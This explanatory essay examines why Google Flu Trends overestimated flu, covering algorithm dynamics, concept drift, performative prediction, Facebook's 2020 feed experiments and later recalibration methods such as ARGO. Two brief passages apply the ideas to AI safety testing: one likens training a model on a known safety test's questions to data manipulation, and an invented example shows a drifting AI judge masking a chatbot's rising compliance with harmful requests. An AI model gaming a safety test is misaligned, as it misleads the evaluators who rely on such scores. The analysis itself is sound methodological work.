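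Another weakness in the design would have made the errors worse, whatever caused the extra searches. Google added all the queries into one total, so a query's influence depended on how often people typed it rather than how well it predicted illness. If a query that normally supplies a fifth of the total doubles, the total rises by 20%. Santillana criticised this use of a single variable because it ignored differences in how individual queries behave over time. Copeland and colleagues accepted much the same point, writing that a large change in the seasonal pattern of even one query could distort the estimates.

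### Unusual epidemics

Olson and colleagues suggested that the epidemics had changed as well as the way people searched. The epidemics during Flu Trends' live use differed from those in its fitting data in their season, geographic unevenness, and patients' ages. The spring 2009 wave, for example, came outside the normal flu season, hit New York hard while largely sparing many other regions, and mostly affected younger people. Age matters because an adult may search on behalf of a sick child, who in Olson and colleagues' example lives in another state. Google's data contained no ages or symptoms, so researchers couldn't use it to check for this.

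Cook and colleagues offered a similar explanation for 2009. They wrote that people may use different words for flu in summer than in winter, and that people were searching less for complications such as pneumonia. They also cited some evidence that people with fairly mild illness had gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, so part of the gap that spring may have come from a change in the CDC's data. For the spring wave, the effect of an unusual epidemic is hard to separate from that of badly chosen queries, because a model built only on winter flu could fail for either reason.

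An unusual epidemic is a poor explanation for the 2012–13 error. Olson and colleagues judged that season roughly comparable in intensity to 2003–04. Both seasons came early, and the H3N2 subtype predominated in both. Google had included 2003–04 in the data for the 2009 model, whose retrospective estimates put that season's peak in the right week. In 2012–13, the estimates peaked three weeks late and at a far higher level than the CDC's. It seems more likely that search behavior had changed than that the flu had. Olson and colleagues also considered this possible and mentioned the media as a potential cause.

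### Nearly four years without an update

Google's failure to update the model allowed errors to build up as the relation between searches and illness changed, though it did not cause that change. Cook and colleagues promised annual updates and wrote that Google's models "are updated annually". But when their paper appeared on 19 August 2011, the American model was almost two years old. The run of overestimates that Lazer and colleagues counted began two days later.

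Copeland and colleagues, who admitted in 2013 that Google had not made these updates, also provided the nearest thing there is to a measurement of what that cost. They refitted the 2009 model to data from 2003 to 2012 and listed its estimates for the worst weeks beside the live ones. They did the same with Elastic Net, a kind of regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. Subtracting the CDC's figure from each estimate gives these errors, in percentage points:

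| Week beginning | Live model | Refitted model | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | +1.83 | +0.10 | −0.81 |
| 30 December 2012 | +3.97 | +1.73 | +0.50 |
| 6 January 2013 | +5.78 | +3.29 | +1.87 |
| 13 January 2013 | +6.04 | +3.69 | +1.30 |
| 20 January 2013 | +5.19 | +3.22 | +1.17 |

Refitting reduced the average error over the five weeks from 4.6 points to 2.4, so an update might have prevented about half of it. The refitted model was almost exactly right in the week of the CDC's peak, but three weeks later it was 82% too high. This suggests that the relation between searches and illness had shifted in a lasting way, which refitting could correct, and that searching also surged after Christmas, which refitting could not correct. News coverage is the obvious candidate for the surge. The lasting shift could have come from changes in the search engine, in people's habits,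 or in both.

This division is rough. Copeland and colleagues do not say when in 2012 the refitting data ended, and a refit that ran into December would have included some of the actual flu figures for the first week. The refit may also have changed which queries the model used. Elastic Net reduced the average error to 1.1 points, apparently without data on news coverage, since Copeland and colleagues describe using that data as a separate improvement. But Google tried Elastic Net after the estimates had failed, when it already knew the correct figures. Its success suggests that some queries had surged much more than others, which either news coverage or suggested searches could have caused.

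### The secret list of queries

Researchers could have tested most of these explanations with the list of queries and a weekly count for each. Google refused to publish the list because searches for one query had jumped when the *New York Times* printed that query in 2008. InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It* noted the irony that an algorithm built on public data had to stay private so that no one would bias it. Olson and colleagues wrote that, without the queries, it was difficult to identify the reasons for the poor performance or to recommend improvements.

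The dilemma was real, because a published list would have attracted curious people, and anyone who wanted to fake an epidemic would have known what to type. But the evidence for this danger was thin. Copeland and colleagues mention a single query and give no figures for it. They also say that surges caused by news usually pass within a week, and Google had built its spike detectors to remove that kind of surge.

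Google could have let outside researchers examine its queries in confidence, or published a model's queries after retiring it. Even the second option carried some risk, because the 2009 model shared 11 queries with the original, and these accounted for half of the new model's volume. Lazer accepted that Google had legitimate commercial interests and that privacy was a concern, but thought it could have disclosed much more. For example, data on how much the media wrote about flu involve no one's privacy, yet Lazer and colleagues complained that Google had neither released the data behind its 2013 correction nor explained how it had collected them. They also accused Google of publishing misleading sample queries. They wrote in *Science* that these did not seem strongly related to either the Flu Trends estimates or the CDC's figures, and guessed that Google's engineers had wanted to hide the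 real ones.

Later work has not settled how much each cause contributed. Kandula and Shaman measured the size of the errors but did not divide them among the possible causes. Duclos argues that anxious searching, Google's changes to its search page, and the decision not to feed the CDC's latest reports into the model all contributed, but does not estimate their shares of the error.

To test whether changes to the search engine inflated the estimates, a researcher would need the weekly volume of every query in the model, a record of which searches began with a click on a suggestion, and the dates on which each change reached users. If clicks on suggestions made up most of the extra searches from 2011 onwards, that would be strong evidence that the changes were responsible. If people had typed most of them unprompted, changing habits or the news would be a better explanation. The original reason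 for secrecy was to protect the live estimates, which ended when the service closed in 2015, but Google's public archive contains only the historic estimates.

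## What is algorithm dynamics, and where else has it distorted measurement?

In their 2014 *Science* article, Lazer's team defined algorithm dynamics as the changes that engineers make to improve a commercial service and the changes in how consumers use it. Both alter the data that the service produces, so they can shift any measure built on those data. The idea applies to any measure that depends on a system someone else runs for their own purposes.

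Blue team dynamics are changes made by the platform's owner, such as the search features Google added in 2011 and 2012. Red team dynamics occur when the people being measured manipulate the data for their own gain. For example, campaigns and companies knew that journalists watched Twitter's trending topics, and used various tactics to make their candidate or product trend. A developer who trained a model on the questions of a known safety test would be doing much the same. The researchers saw no sign of red team dynamics in Google Flu Trends, but warned that the better such monitoring works, the more tempting it becomes to manipulate the data. The definition of algorithm dynamics also includes users who just change their habits, though they fit neither category.

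### A score and its apparatus

A simple model shows why such changes are so hard to see from the score itself:

M_t = a_t + b_t × θ_t + ε_t

Here M_t is the score at time t, θ_t is the true level of the thing measured, and ε_t is random noise. The offset a_t and the sensitivity b_t describe the measuring apparatus. The offset is what the score would be if θ_t were zero, and the sensitivity is how far the score moves when θ_t rises by one unit. For flu, healthy people who search because of a news story add to a_t, while a results page that leads each sick person to search twice as often doubles b_t.

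Between two dates, the score changes by

M₂ − M₁ = (a₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₁) × θ₁ + b₂ × (θ₂ − θ₁) + noise

Only the third term involves a change in θ. Someone who has just the scores knows the left-hand side but none of the terms on the right. Some change in a could make any change in θ fit the same two scores, so the scores alone cannot establish even whether θ went up or down. More data would reduce the noise but would not affect a or b, so an estimate from a huge data set can be very precise and still wrong.

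Suppose that an evaluator wants to know what share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses, and uses a second AI model as the judge. The judge recognises a share s of the real refusals and wrongly marks a share f of the other answers as refusals. The reported refusal rate is then f + (s − f) × θ, so a is f and b is s − f. In this invented case, the evaluator switches to a new judge between two tests:

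| | Earlier test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate (θ) | 90% | 80% |
| Real refusals that the judge recognises (s) | 90% | 98% |
| Other answers that the judge marks as refusals (f, or a) | 5% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (b = s − f) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Reported refusal rate (M) | 81.5% | 84.4% |

The chatbot now complies with 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, yet its reported refusal rate has risen by 2.9 points. The higher offset adds 25 points, while the lower sensitivity subtracts 15.3 and the real decline in refusals subtracts 6.8.

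Between the weeks of 23 December 2012 and 13 January 2013, Google's estimate rose while the CDC's figure fell. If the offset was zero throughout, the sensitivity is Google's estimate divided by the CDC's figure, and it rose from 1.30 to 2.34. If the sensitivity instead stayed at 1.30, the offset rose from zero to 4.7 points. Even using the CDC's figures for θ, we cannot tell from these two weeks which of the two changed. This is partly why it is hard to separate the effect of frightened healthy people, who would mostly raise the offset, from that of sick people whom Google had prompted to search more, who would raise the sensitivity.

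Comparisons made at the same time are safer. If an evaluator tests two chatbots on the same day with a judge that treats both alike, a and b are the same for both. As long as b is positive, the scores will then put the chatbots in the right order, apart from noise.

### Drift and confounding

In *Drifting*, a section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*, the sociologist Matthew Salganik instead distinguishes changes in who uses a system (population drift), how they use it (usage or behavioral drift) and the system itself (system drift). During the 2012 US presidential election, for instance, the proportion of political tweets written by women fluctuated from day to day, so an apparent change of mood on Twitter might only have been a change in who was tweeting. Lazer's team has no separate name for population drift, which can change a score even if no individual user behaves differently.

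Salganik illustrates usage drift with the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Turkey. Protesters stopped using the protest hashtags once everybody knew the topic, because the tags took up scarce characters. Hashtag use fell while the protests continued and even intensified. Zeynep Tufekci, who studied the protests, noticed this because she was observing them in person as well as on Twitter, and she learned the reasons from interviews. Anyone who had only counted hashtags would have concluded that discussion of the protests was fading.

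A platform can also distort a measure without changing. Salganik calls this algorithmic confounding, and in the *Algorithmically confounded* section of *Bit by Bit*, he gives the example of a surprisingly large number of Facebook users who had about 20 friends because Facebook encouraged people with few friends to add more until they reached 20. This pattern could stay stable for years and still reflect Facebook's design more than its users' social behavior.

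Confounding is harder to detect when engineers have built a social theory into the product. Sociologists had known since the 1970s that two friends of the same person are more likely than chance to be friends with each other. Researchers found the same pattern on Facebook, but Facebook's "People You May Know" feature strengthens it by suggesting friends of friends. Malik and Pfeffer, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, point to data from before and after a feature was introduced as one way to separate its effect from people's own tendencies. This doesn't work if every model and data set dates from after the change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) describe this problem in recommendation systems, where engineers train each new system on the choices people made under the previous one. They argue that each round of this makes users' behaviour more alike.

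### Concept drift and performative prediction

In machine learning, the nearest equivalent is concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates a model's data. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, from real drift, a change in the distribution of outcomes for a given input. Google Flu Trends used the share of searches that were flu-related to predict the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. If a severe winter raised searches and illness in their usual proportion, that would be virtual drift, and the formula could still work. Real drift would occur if the same share of searches came to correspond to less illness.

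*Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), a paper about estimating flow rates with a model, notes that Y alone is not enough to tell real drift from virtual drift. X alone is not enough either, and Google had only X for the current week until the CDC published its figures. The survey also distinguishes abrupt drift from gradual drift, and the flu errors seem to have included both.

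Most work on concept drift treats the change as something that happens to the model from outside. But a prediction can itself cause the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write the data as a distribution D(φ) that depends on which model φ is in use. (Their own symbol for the model is θ, which here already stands for the thing measured.) This leads to two different ideas of a good model, which *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out as follows:

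stable: φ_S minimises Risk(φ, D(φ_S)) over all φ

optimal: φ_O minimises Risk(φ, D(φ)) over all φ

A stable model has the lowest average error on the data that arise when people use that model, so refitting it to those data would not change it. An optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces. The two can differ because some other model might produce data that are easier to predict.

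Google Flu Trends may have been performative to some degree, through the alarming headlines that Duclos described. Suppose that true ILI is 4%, and that every percentage point Google publishes frightens enough healthy people into searching to add half a point to the raw search signal. The estimate settles at 8%, since 4 plus half of 8 is 8. Google notices the error and refits the formula to halve the signal. But the lower estimate frightens fewer people, so the signal shrinks and the estimate drops to 2.7%. Further refits give 4.8%, then 3.6%, and gradually approach 4%, where the formula multiplies the signal by two-thirds. That formula would have fit data from before the launch badly, but it is accurate when people react to the published estimates. Perdomo and colleagues make the general point that stable predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, not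 against past outcomes.

In this example, the refits settle only because each published point adds less than one point to the signal. If it added more, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues work out general conditions under which repeated retraining converges. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes one way to damp the swings by adding a penalty that prevents large jumps from one refit to the next.

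Performative prediction covers much of what Lazer's team called red team dynamics, because people who adjust their behaviour to get a more favourable prediction are reacting to the model. It does not cover most blue team changes. Google's engineers did not redesign the results page in response to Flu Trends' estimates, so studying how people respond to those estimates would not have predicted the redesign.

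### The Facebook experiment of 2020

Platform changes can also complicate randomised experiments, which are normally protected against changes over time because both groups experience the same events. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees that included David Lazer, reported an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For a randomly chosen group of consenting users, they replaced the usual algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the change had no detectable effect on polarization.

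Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithmic feed had changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. In that period, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they had not reported that the system they studied changed partway through.

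Bagchi and colleagues used a separate data set from Meta to estimate how much difference the changes made. The share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after election day. They report that the original experiment found a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. They concluded that the temporary changes could explain a considerable part of that difference.

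The emergency measures probably do not explain the whole difference between the feeds. If they cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24% for the whole experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic feed's share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's. If the cut applied only from election day on, a little over half the experiment, the share would have been about 32% lower. These figures are rough, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election misinformation may have inflated the 24%. But they suggest that the algorithm had a real benefit, which the emergency measures exaggerated.

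*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same collaboration with Meta, questioned whether the ranking had changed much at all. The team traced about a billion posts that people re-shared between July 2020 and February 2021. The number of misinformation posts with at least 100 re-shares fell by about 90% from July to December, compared with about 30% for all posts. As far as the team could tell, the ranking system had not changed significantly, but content moderation (decisions to remove, label or demote posts) had. This distinction matters for the experiment because a post that Facebook removes disappears from both kinds of feed, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them, while demoting a post mainly affects people whose feed an algorithm ranks.

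The team also compared periods in which Facebook had few or many emergency measures in place. For posts with at least 100 re-shares, the average number of re-shares was:

| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 9 October 2020 | Few | 770 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 928 |
| 10 December to 1 January 2021 | Few | 572 | 885 |
| From 1 January | Many | 534 | 798 |

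In the first period of intense moderation, the average for misinformation fell by 36%, while the average for all posts fell by only 2%. The misinformation average partly recovered when Facebook relaxed the measures. This is good evidence that the platform caused the drop, since a general loss of interest would have affected other posts too. The pattern did not repeat in January, when the average fell slightly more for all posts than for misinformation. The dates are also approximate, because Meta did not provide the further details that the team's academic members had requested and the team had to reconstruct them from public sources. Lazer said in Northeastern University's *Misinformation spread differently than most content on Facebook during the 2020 election* that Facebook had "pressed many buttons" and that "we can't really say which one of them mattered."

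*Science*, which had published the experiment, ran an editorial about the criticism. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, editor in chief Holden Thorp wanted readers of the paper to know about the concerns, with another election approaching. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. Even if it had been, readers of the paper had no way of knowing about those actions. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, while platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying it could therefore change its algorithm to look better.

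### How long a finding lasts

Even if the experiment had correctly measured the effect of Facebook's feed as it was in late 2020, it would still be unclear whether the result applies to the feed today. The political scientist Kevin Munger calls this a question of temporal validity. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds in settings other than the one researchers studied, and *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) defines temporal validity as external validity when the other setting is in the future. Munger gives the example of research on government censorship from before smartphones. No study from that period, however large its sample, could have estimated how censorship works when most people carry a camera with internet access, because there were no such cases to observe.

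Munger thinks that knowledge about online behaviour decays unusually fast. Munger's later *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* applies this argument to the Meta experiments, praising their rigour but arguing that nobody could ever replicate them. Instagram had made its feed much more algorithmic in 2021 under pressure from TikTok, so a study conducted in 2020 and published in 2023 was "already historical". *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, a reply by three political methodologists, accepts that the problem exists but suggests that Munger's conclusions may be too pessimistic for research in practice.

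More recent evidence from X, formerly Twitter, gives some support to Munger's caution. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users in which turning on the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. X is a different platform with a different algorithm, so this does not contradict the Facebook result. But if an algorithm's effects outlast its use, turning it off for three months, as Guess and colleagues did, could leave people's attitudes unchanged even if the algorithm had helped form them.

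### Google Trends and the move to chatbots

Researchers still use Google Trends, the public site that shows how popular a search has been over time, to study topics such as disease and unemployment. Its numbers for past weeks can change. Google reports a search's share of all searches on a scale where the highest point in the chosen period is 100. If a later week has twice the share of the old peak, the old peak drops from 100 to 50 in any download that includes both weeks, even though the past searches are the same. Google also calculates the figures from a sample of searches, so downloads of the same period on different days can differ, especially for rare searches.

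Researchers can reduce the sampling error by averaging several downloads, but this doesn't correct for changes in how Google collects the data. Notes on Google's charts mark a change in how it assigned searches to places at the start of 2011, and changes to its data collection at the start of 2016 and 2022. The notes give the date of each change but not the size or direction of its effect. In the model above, averaging shrinks ε, while these changes alter a and b.

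The way people use a search engine can change quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (Cai and Sousa-Pinto, 2022) used the previous four years of American flu searches to forecast searches for the year from 21 January 2020. Actual searches exceeded the forecast's upper limit in 6 of the first 13 weeks. The correlation between flu searches and the CDC's ILI figures fell from 0.90 in the year before to 0.64, while the correlation between searches and the amount of news about flu stayed about the same (0.71 and 0.75).

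Cai and Sousa-Pinto suggest that news coverage may have caused the unusual searches. The fall in the correlation with ILI is harder to interpret, because the CDC's figures could include patients with undiagnosed COVID-19, so those figures, like searches, may have become a worse guide to flu that year.

AI could change search data in both of the ways that Lazer's team described. Google now places AI-written answers above many of its results, which is a blue team change, and people can take their health questions to a chatbot instead, which is a change in use. Like Google's earlier health features, the AI-written answers could either prompt more searches or make some unnecessary. The effect of chatbots on flu estimates depends on which questions move to them. Suppose people make a million searches in a week, 10,000 of them about flu. If 30% of the flu searches and 10% of the others go to chatbots,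 the flu share falls from 1% to 0.78%, and a formula fitted to the old habits would estimate roughly a fifth less illness. If 10% of both go, the share stays at 1%, and Google Trends would show no change because it publishes shares, not counts. To measure how far health questions have moved, researchers would need search counts from Google or a regular survey that asks people where they look things up when they are ill.

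## Would continual recalibration have prevented the failure?

Continual recalibration would almost certainly have kept Google's estimate from reaching more than twice the CDC's figure in January 2013. Researchers have since tested several methods on past data that would have removed most of that winter's error. But most of the improvement came from the CDC's recent figures, while the search data added less, and in some tests nothing.

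### Correcting for the last known error

Google's errors followed a pattern. An estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the time of year. Errors like these are partly predictable, so a model can correct for them. In 2014 Lazer's team proposed combining Google's estimate with the CDC's past figures, Google's latest known errors and the season. Lazer and colleagues wrote out the regression in their follow-up paper:

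flu(t) = α + β1 × gflu(t) + β2 × flu(t−2) + β3 × [gflu(t−2) − flu(t−2)] + β4 × [gflu(t−3) − flu(t−3)] + γ(w)

Here flu(t) is the CDC's figure for week t, gflu(t) is Google's estimate for the same week, and γ(w) is a constant for that week of the year. The square brackets contain Google's errors from two and three weeks earlier, the most recent ones known if the CDC's data arrive two weeks late. If β1 were 1, β3 were −1 and everything else were zero, the formula would subtract Google's error of two weeks earlier from its current estimate. Regression on past data gives the weights that would have worked best, and refitting it as new reports arrive keeps them current.

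On weeks outside the fitting data, Google's estimates had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points. A model using only past CDC figures and the season did better, with an error of 0.311, and combining the two reduced that error by a quarter, to 0.232. Lazer's team thought that with this correction Google Flu Trends would probably not have made headlines.

The combined model also did best in the first 30 weeks after Google's 2013 revision. Its error was 0.085 points, compared with 0.211 for Google's new model and 0.233 for a model based on past CDC figures and the season. Thirty weeks were too few for a statistically significant national result, but the improvement across the CDC's ten regions was significant.

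### A worked example from January 2013

Copeland and colleagues published weekly figures that can be used to try a simple correction by hand. This is only an illustration, because it uses the CDC's figures as later reported rather than those available at the time.

In the week beginning 30 December 2012, Google's estimate was 8.62% and the CDC's figure was 4.65%, a ratio of 1.85. Two weeks later, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Dividing Google's later estimate by the earlier ratio gives 5.70%, which removes about four-fifths of the error. But repeating the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier, without using Google's estimate at all, would have given 4.65%, which is much closer.

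The reason is clearer if the same sum is written another way:

10.56 ÷ (8.62 ÷ 4.65) = 4.65 × (10.56 ÷ 8.62) = 5.70

The correction raises the CDC's last known figure by 23% because Google's estimate had risen by that much since then, but the CDC's figure had fallen by 3%. Dividing by an old ratio corrects the level of an estimate, but it can't correct an estimate that is moving in the wrong direction.

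The result also depends on how old the latest CDC figure is. The CDC published each Friday, so until Thursday the newest figure was for the week before last, and on Friday and Saturday it was for the previous week. The table shows both cases:

| Week beginning | CDC | Google | Google ÷ ratio two weeks earlier | CDC figure two weeks earlier | Google ÷ ratio one week earlier | CDC figure one week earlier |
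|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.77% | 6.07% | 5.45% | 4.65% |
| 13 January | 4.52% | 10.56% | 5.70% | 4.65% | 4.52% | 4.33% |
| 20 January | 4.22% | 9.41% | 4.03% | 4.33% | 4.03% | 4.52% |

With the ratio from one week earlier, the correction for 13 January is exactly right and more accurate than repetition. With the older ratio, repetition is more accurate in all three weeks. The CDC's first figure for the week of 30 December was 4.3%, and using that provisional figure would have lowered the corrected estimate from 5.70% to 5.27%.

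Retraining the old model helped less. For the week of 13 January, Google's refitted model gave 8.21% and Elastic Net gave 5.82%. Google also tried lasso (a regression that sets the weights of unhelpful queries to zero), which gave 6.88%, and a model labelled BSTS, which gave 6.27%. The hand correction came slightly closer than any of them that week, although Elastic Net was clearly better the week before. Refitting to nine years of data gives little weight to a change in the last few weeks, which is all the hand correction uses.

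### How far to trust a rise in searches

The hand correction assumes that illness has changed in the same proportion as Google's estimate. Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, let the data decide how much of that change to believe. Their formula can be written as:

estimate(t) = flu(t−1) × [1 + c × (gflu(t) ÷ gflu(t−1) − 1)]

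The formula repeats the CDC's last figure if c is 0, and is the hand correction with a one-week lag if c is 1. The best value of c for October 2010 to July 2013 was 0.65, so when Google's estimate rose 10%, the formula raised the CDC's last figure by 6.5%.

The squared errors over those 147 weeks added up to 177.4 for Google's estimates, 17.0 for repeating the CDC's first figure for the previous week, and 12.1 for the formula. Repeating the CDC's figure removed 90% of Google's total, and the formula, which also used the searches, removed 93%. In the 29 weeks when flu was above the CDC's seasonal baseline, the formula came within 10% of the true figure 17 times, repetition 12 times and Google twice.

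A correction devised after a failure may fit only that failure. Martin and colleagues checked this by estimating c from the two years before the 2012–13 season and got 0.66, almost the same value. Google could therefore have set the constant in advance, though nobody had yet proposed the formula. However, the constant ranged from 0.35 to 1.0 across the ten regions, and the best national value for 2013–14, after Google had changed its model, was 1.1. The old value of 0.65 still gave smaller errors that season than either Google or repetition.

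### Models that relearn every week

In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) refitted a whole model each week to a short moving window of weeks. They used a standard time-series model that predicts the current level of flu from recent levels. Adding Google's estimates lowered the mean absolute error by 16.0% with a window of 32 weeks, 21.3% with 16 weeks and 52.7% with four.

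The last figure overstates how useful the searches were, because the model without Google's estimates did poorly when given only four weeks of history. Its median error was 0.137 points, compared with 0.095 for the longer windows. With Google's estimates, the median error was 0.082 for the four-week window and 0.067 for the 32-week one, so the shortest window produced the biggest improvement but the worst estimates. Preis and Moat also used CDC data from after most revisions, which would not have been available at the time.

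Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*, went back to individual searches. They took the 100 queries that best matched the CDC's data up to March 2009 and gave each its own weight:

logit(I(t)) = sum over queries of a_i(t) × logit(Q_i(t)) + e

I(t) is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, Q_i(t) is the share of searches for query i, and e is the error. The weights a_i(t) depend on t because lasso re-estimated them every week, using CDC data up to two weeks before. Lasso gave "st louis cardinals spring training" a weight near zero almost every week, so no one had to remove it by hand.

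This model also overestimated the 2012–13 peak, at 7.7% compared with 6.1% for the CDC and 10.6% for Google. Two weeks later, when the CDC's data first showed the error, recalibration reduced the influence of searches about flu incubation and changed dozens of other weights. The model's root mean square error for the season was 0.9 points, less than half of Google's 2.2, but its correlation with the CDC's figures was slightly lower (0.919 compared with 0.927).

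Yang and colleagues added the CDC's past figures to this approach. They called their model ARGO, for "autoregression with Google search data":

y(t) = μ + Σ α_j × y(t−j) + Σ β_i × X_i(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the logit of the CDC's figure for week t. The first sum covers the previous 52 weeks, so the model can use both the latest level of flu and the level a year earlier. The second sum covers 100 search terms, where X_i(t) is the logarithm of how often people searched for term i. Every week the model re-estimates all its weights from the previous 104 weeks.

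That means 153 unknown numbers and only 104 weeks of data, so ordinary regression has no unique answer. ARGO instead minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

λ × (Σ|α_j| + Σ|β_i|)

The constant λ sets how strict the penalty is. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, and most weights end up at exactly zero. On average, ARGO kept 14 of the 100 search terms in a given week, while the model from Santillana and colleagues kept 38. Many search terms evidently added little to the information in the CDC's past figures.

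Yang and colleagues compared the models from 29 March 2009 to 11 July 2015. Converted to percentage points, the mean absolute errors are:

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Google's estimate with the CDC's last three figures | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| The CDC's last three figures | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Repeating the CDC's last figure | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Santillana and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.33 |
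| Google Flu Trends | 0.37 | 1.63 |

Every alternative avoided the failure of 2012–13, but only ARGO was much better than repetition that season. Relearning from searches alone was no better than repetition. Week-to-week changes show the value of the searches more clearly. Changes in ARGO's estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with changes in the CDC's figures, and even Google's own estimates reached 0.71. The correlation for repetition, which always lags by a week, was 0.44.

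ARGO still made errors when conditions changed suddenly. It underestimated flu in the week when the 2009 pandemic took off, then shifted weight from past CDC figures to searches the next week. In 2012–13 it put the peak one week late. Yang and colleagues warned that any abrupt change to the search engine, or to how it displays health information, would affect ARGO's accuracy, but they expected the model to recover quickly. Its 104-week fitting window could slow that recovery. Ten weeks after such a change, only ten of those weeks would reflect the new relation between searches and flu, and the model would have to rely on recent CDC figures in the meantime.

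Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's published estimates without changing its model. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were Google's estimates for the current week and the three before, and the CDC's figures for the previous three weeks, as first reported if they were from the same season. Excluding 2012–13, mean squared error fell by 44% across the country and its ten regions, which is about a 25% reduction in root mean squared error. For 2012–13, the abstract gives a reduction of 80%, but the table shows the error falling from 5.753 to 0.617, or 89%.

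Kandula and Shaman concluded that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. That seems too strong, because the comparison appears to repeat each first figure as the estimate for the following week. On that basis, the corrected estimates had a lower error in ordinary seasons (0.215 compared with 0.301) but a higher one in 2012–13 (0.617 compared with 0.431). The CDC's first figure had an error of only 0.143 as an estimate for its own week, over nearly the same seasons. The corrected estimates were still useful because they came a week earlier. Adding them to a model that forecast flu one to four weeks ahead reduced its mean squared error from 0.761 to 0.605.

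### One recent number

If repeating the CDC's latest figure works so well, Google may not have needed the searches at all. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) argued for this rule, which they call the recency heuristic, in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*. It is based on psychological research suggesting that people rely on their most recent experience when conditions change quickly. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.20 points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

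These results used the CDC's final figures, which nobody would have had in time. With the figures as first reported, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42, for the weeks with data. A regression that used the same single number and updated its two constants weekly had a slightly lower error, 0.24. However, Yang and colleagues found that ARGO's error was about a third smaller than that of repetition. The rule's performance is therefore a strong argument against Google's model but a much weaker argument against using search data.

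In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle (2021) argued that the rule works because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the average level of flu shifts suddenly, a model built around the old average will miss by roughly the size of the shift every week until someone updates it. The rule misses once and then starts from the new level. A complex model could adapt in the same way if its designers allowed for it.

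The tradeoff is extra noise, since the rule carries over any random variation in last week's figure. The rule also fails when an epidemic is growing exponentially, which is when health officials most need an early warning. If illness doubles every week, the rule always gives half the true level. Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed a second, "trend-recency" rule in their response to the commentaries.

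### A ground truth that also moves

All these methods need a steady supply of official figures, which evaluators of AI safety do not have. They also treat those figures as correct, although ILINet's are revised after publication. Kandula and Shaman note that a week's figure becomes final at least two or three weeks after the week ends, and that some revisions come months later. The first national figure was typically off by about 0.2 points, but in the region that includes California the typical error was about 0.8 points. These errors may not matter much, at least for the national figure, because ARGO's accuracy hardly changed when Yang and colleagues reran it with only the figures available at the time.

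Changes in when people visit doctors are harder to correct for. ILINet reports ILI visits as a percentage of all visits, and many people put off other appointments over Christmas, so the percentage can rise without any increase in flu. Martin and colleagues found that this may have exaggerated the CDC's peak in the week of 23 December 2012. The number of ILI visits peaked two weeks later, in the week of 6 January. Google's estimates peaked the week after that, so they were three weeks late by the CDC's percentage but only one week late by its count of ILI visits.

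A recalibrated model would have learned to reproduce the Christmas peak, because its target was the percentage. It would also raise its estimates if worried people with mild symptoms started going to the doctor. Search data not fitted to ILINet could provide a warning that ILINet itself has shifted, and continual recalibration gives up some of that independence for closer agreement.

One way around this is to check searches against a survey of the general population. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence*, published in 2025, compared them with an infection study in England from the winter of 2023–24, which recorded people's symptoms whether or not they saw a doctor. The search data matched the timing, shape and number of the survey's peaks, and grew at similar rates. The two series were on different scales, so the match supports using searches to track rises and falls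 in illness but not to estimate its level.

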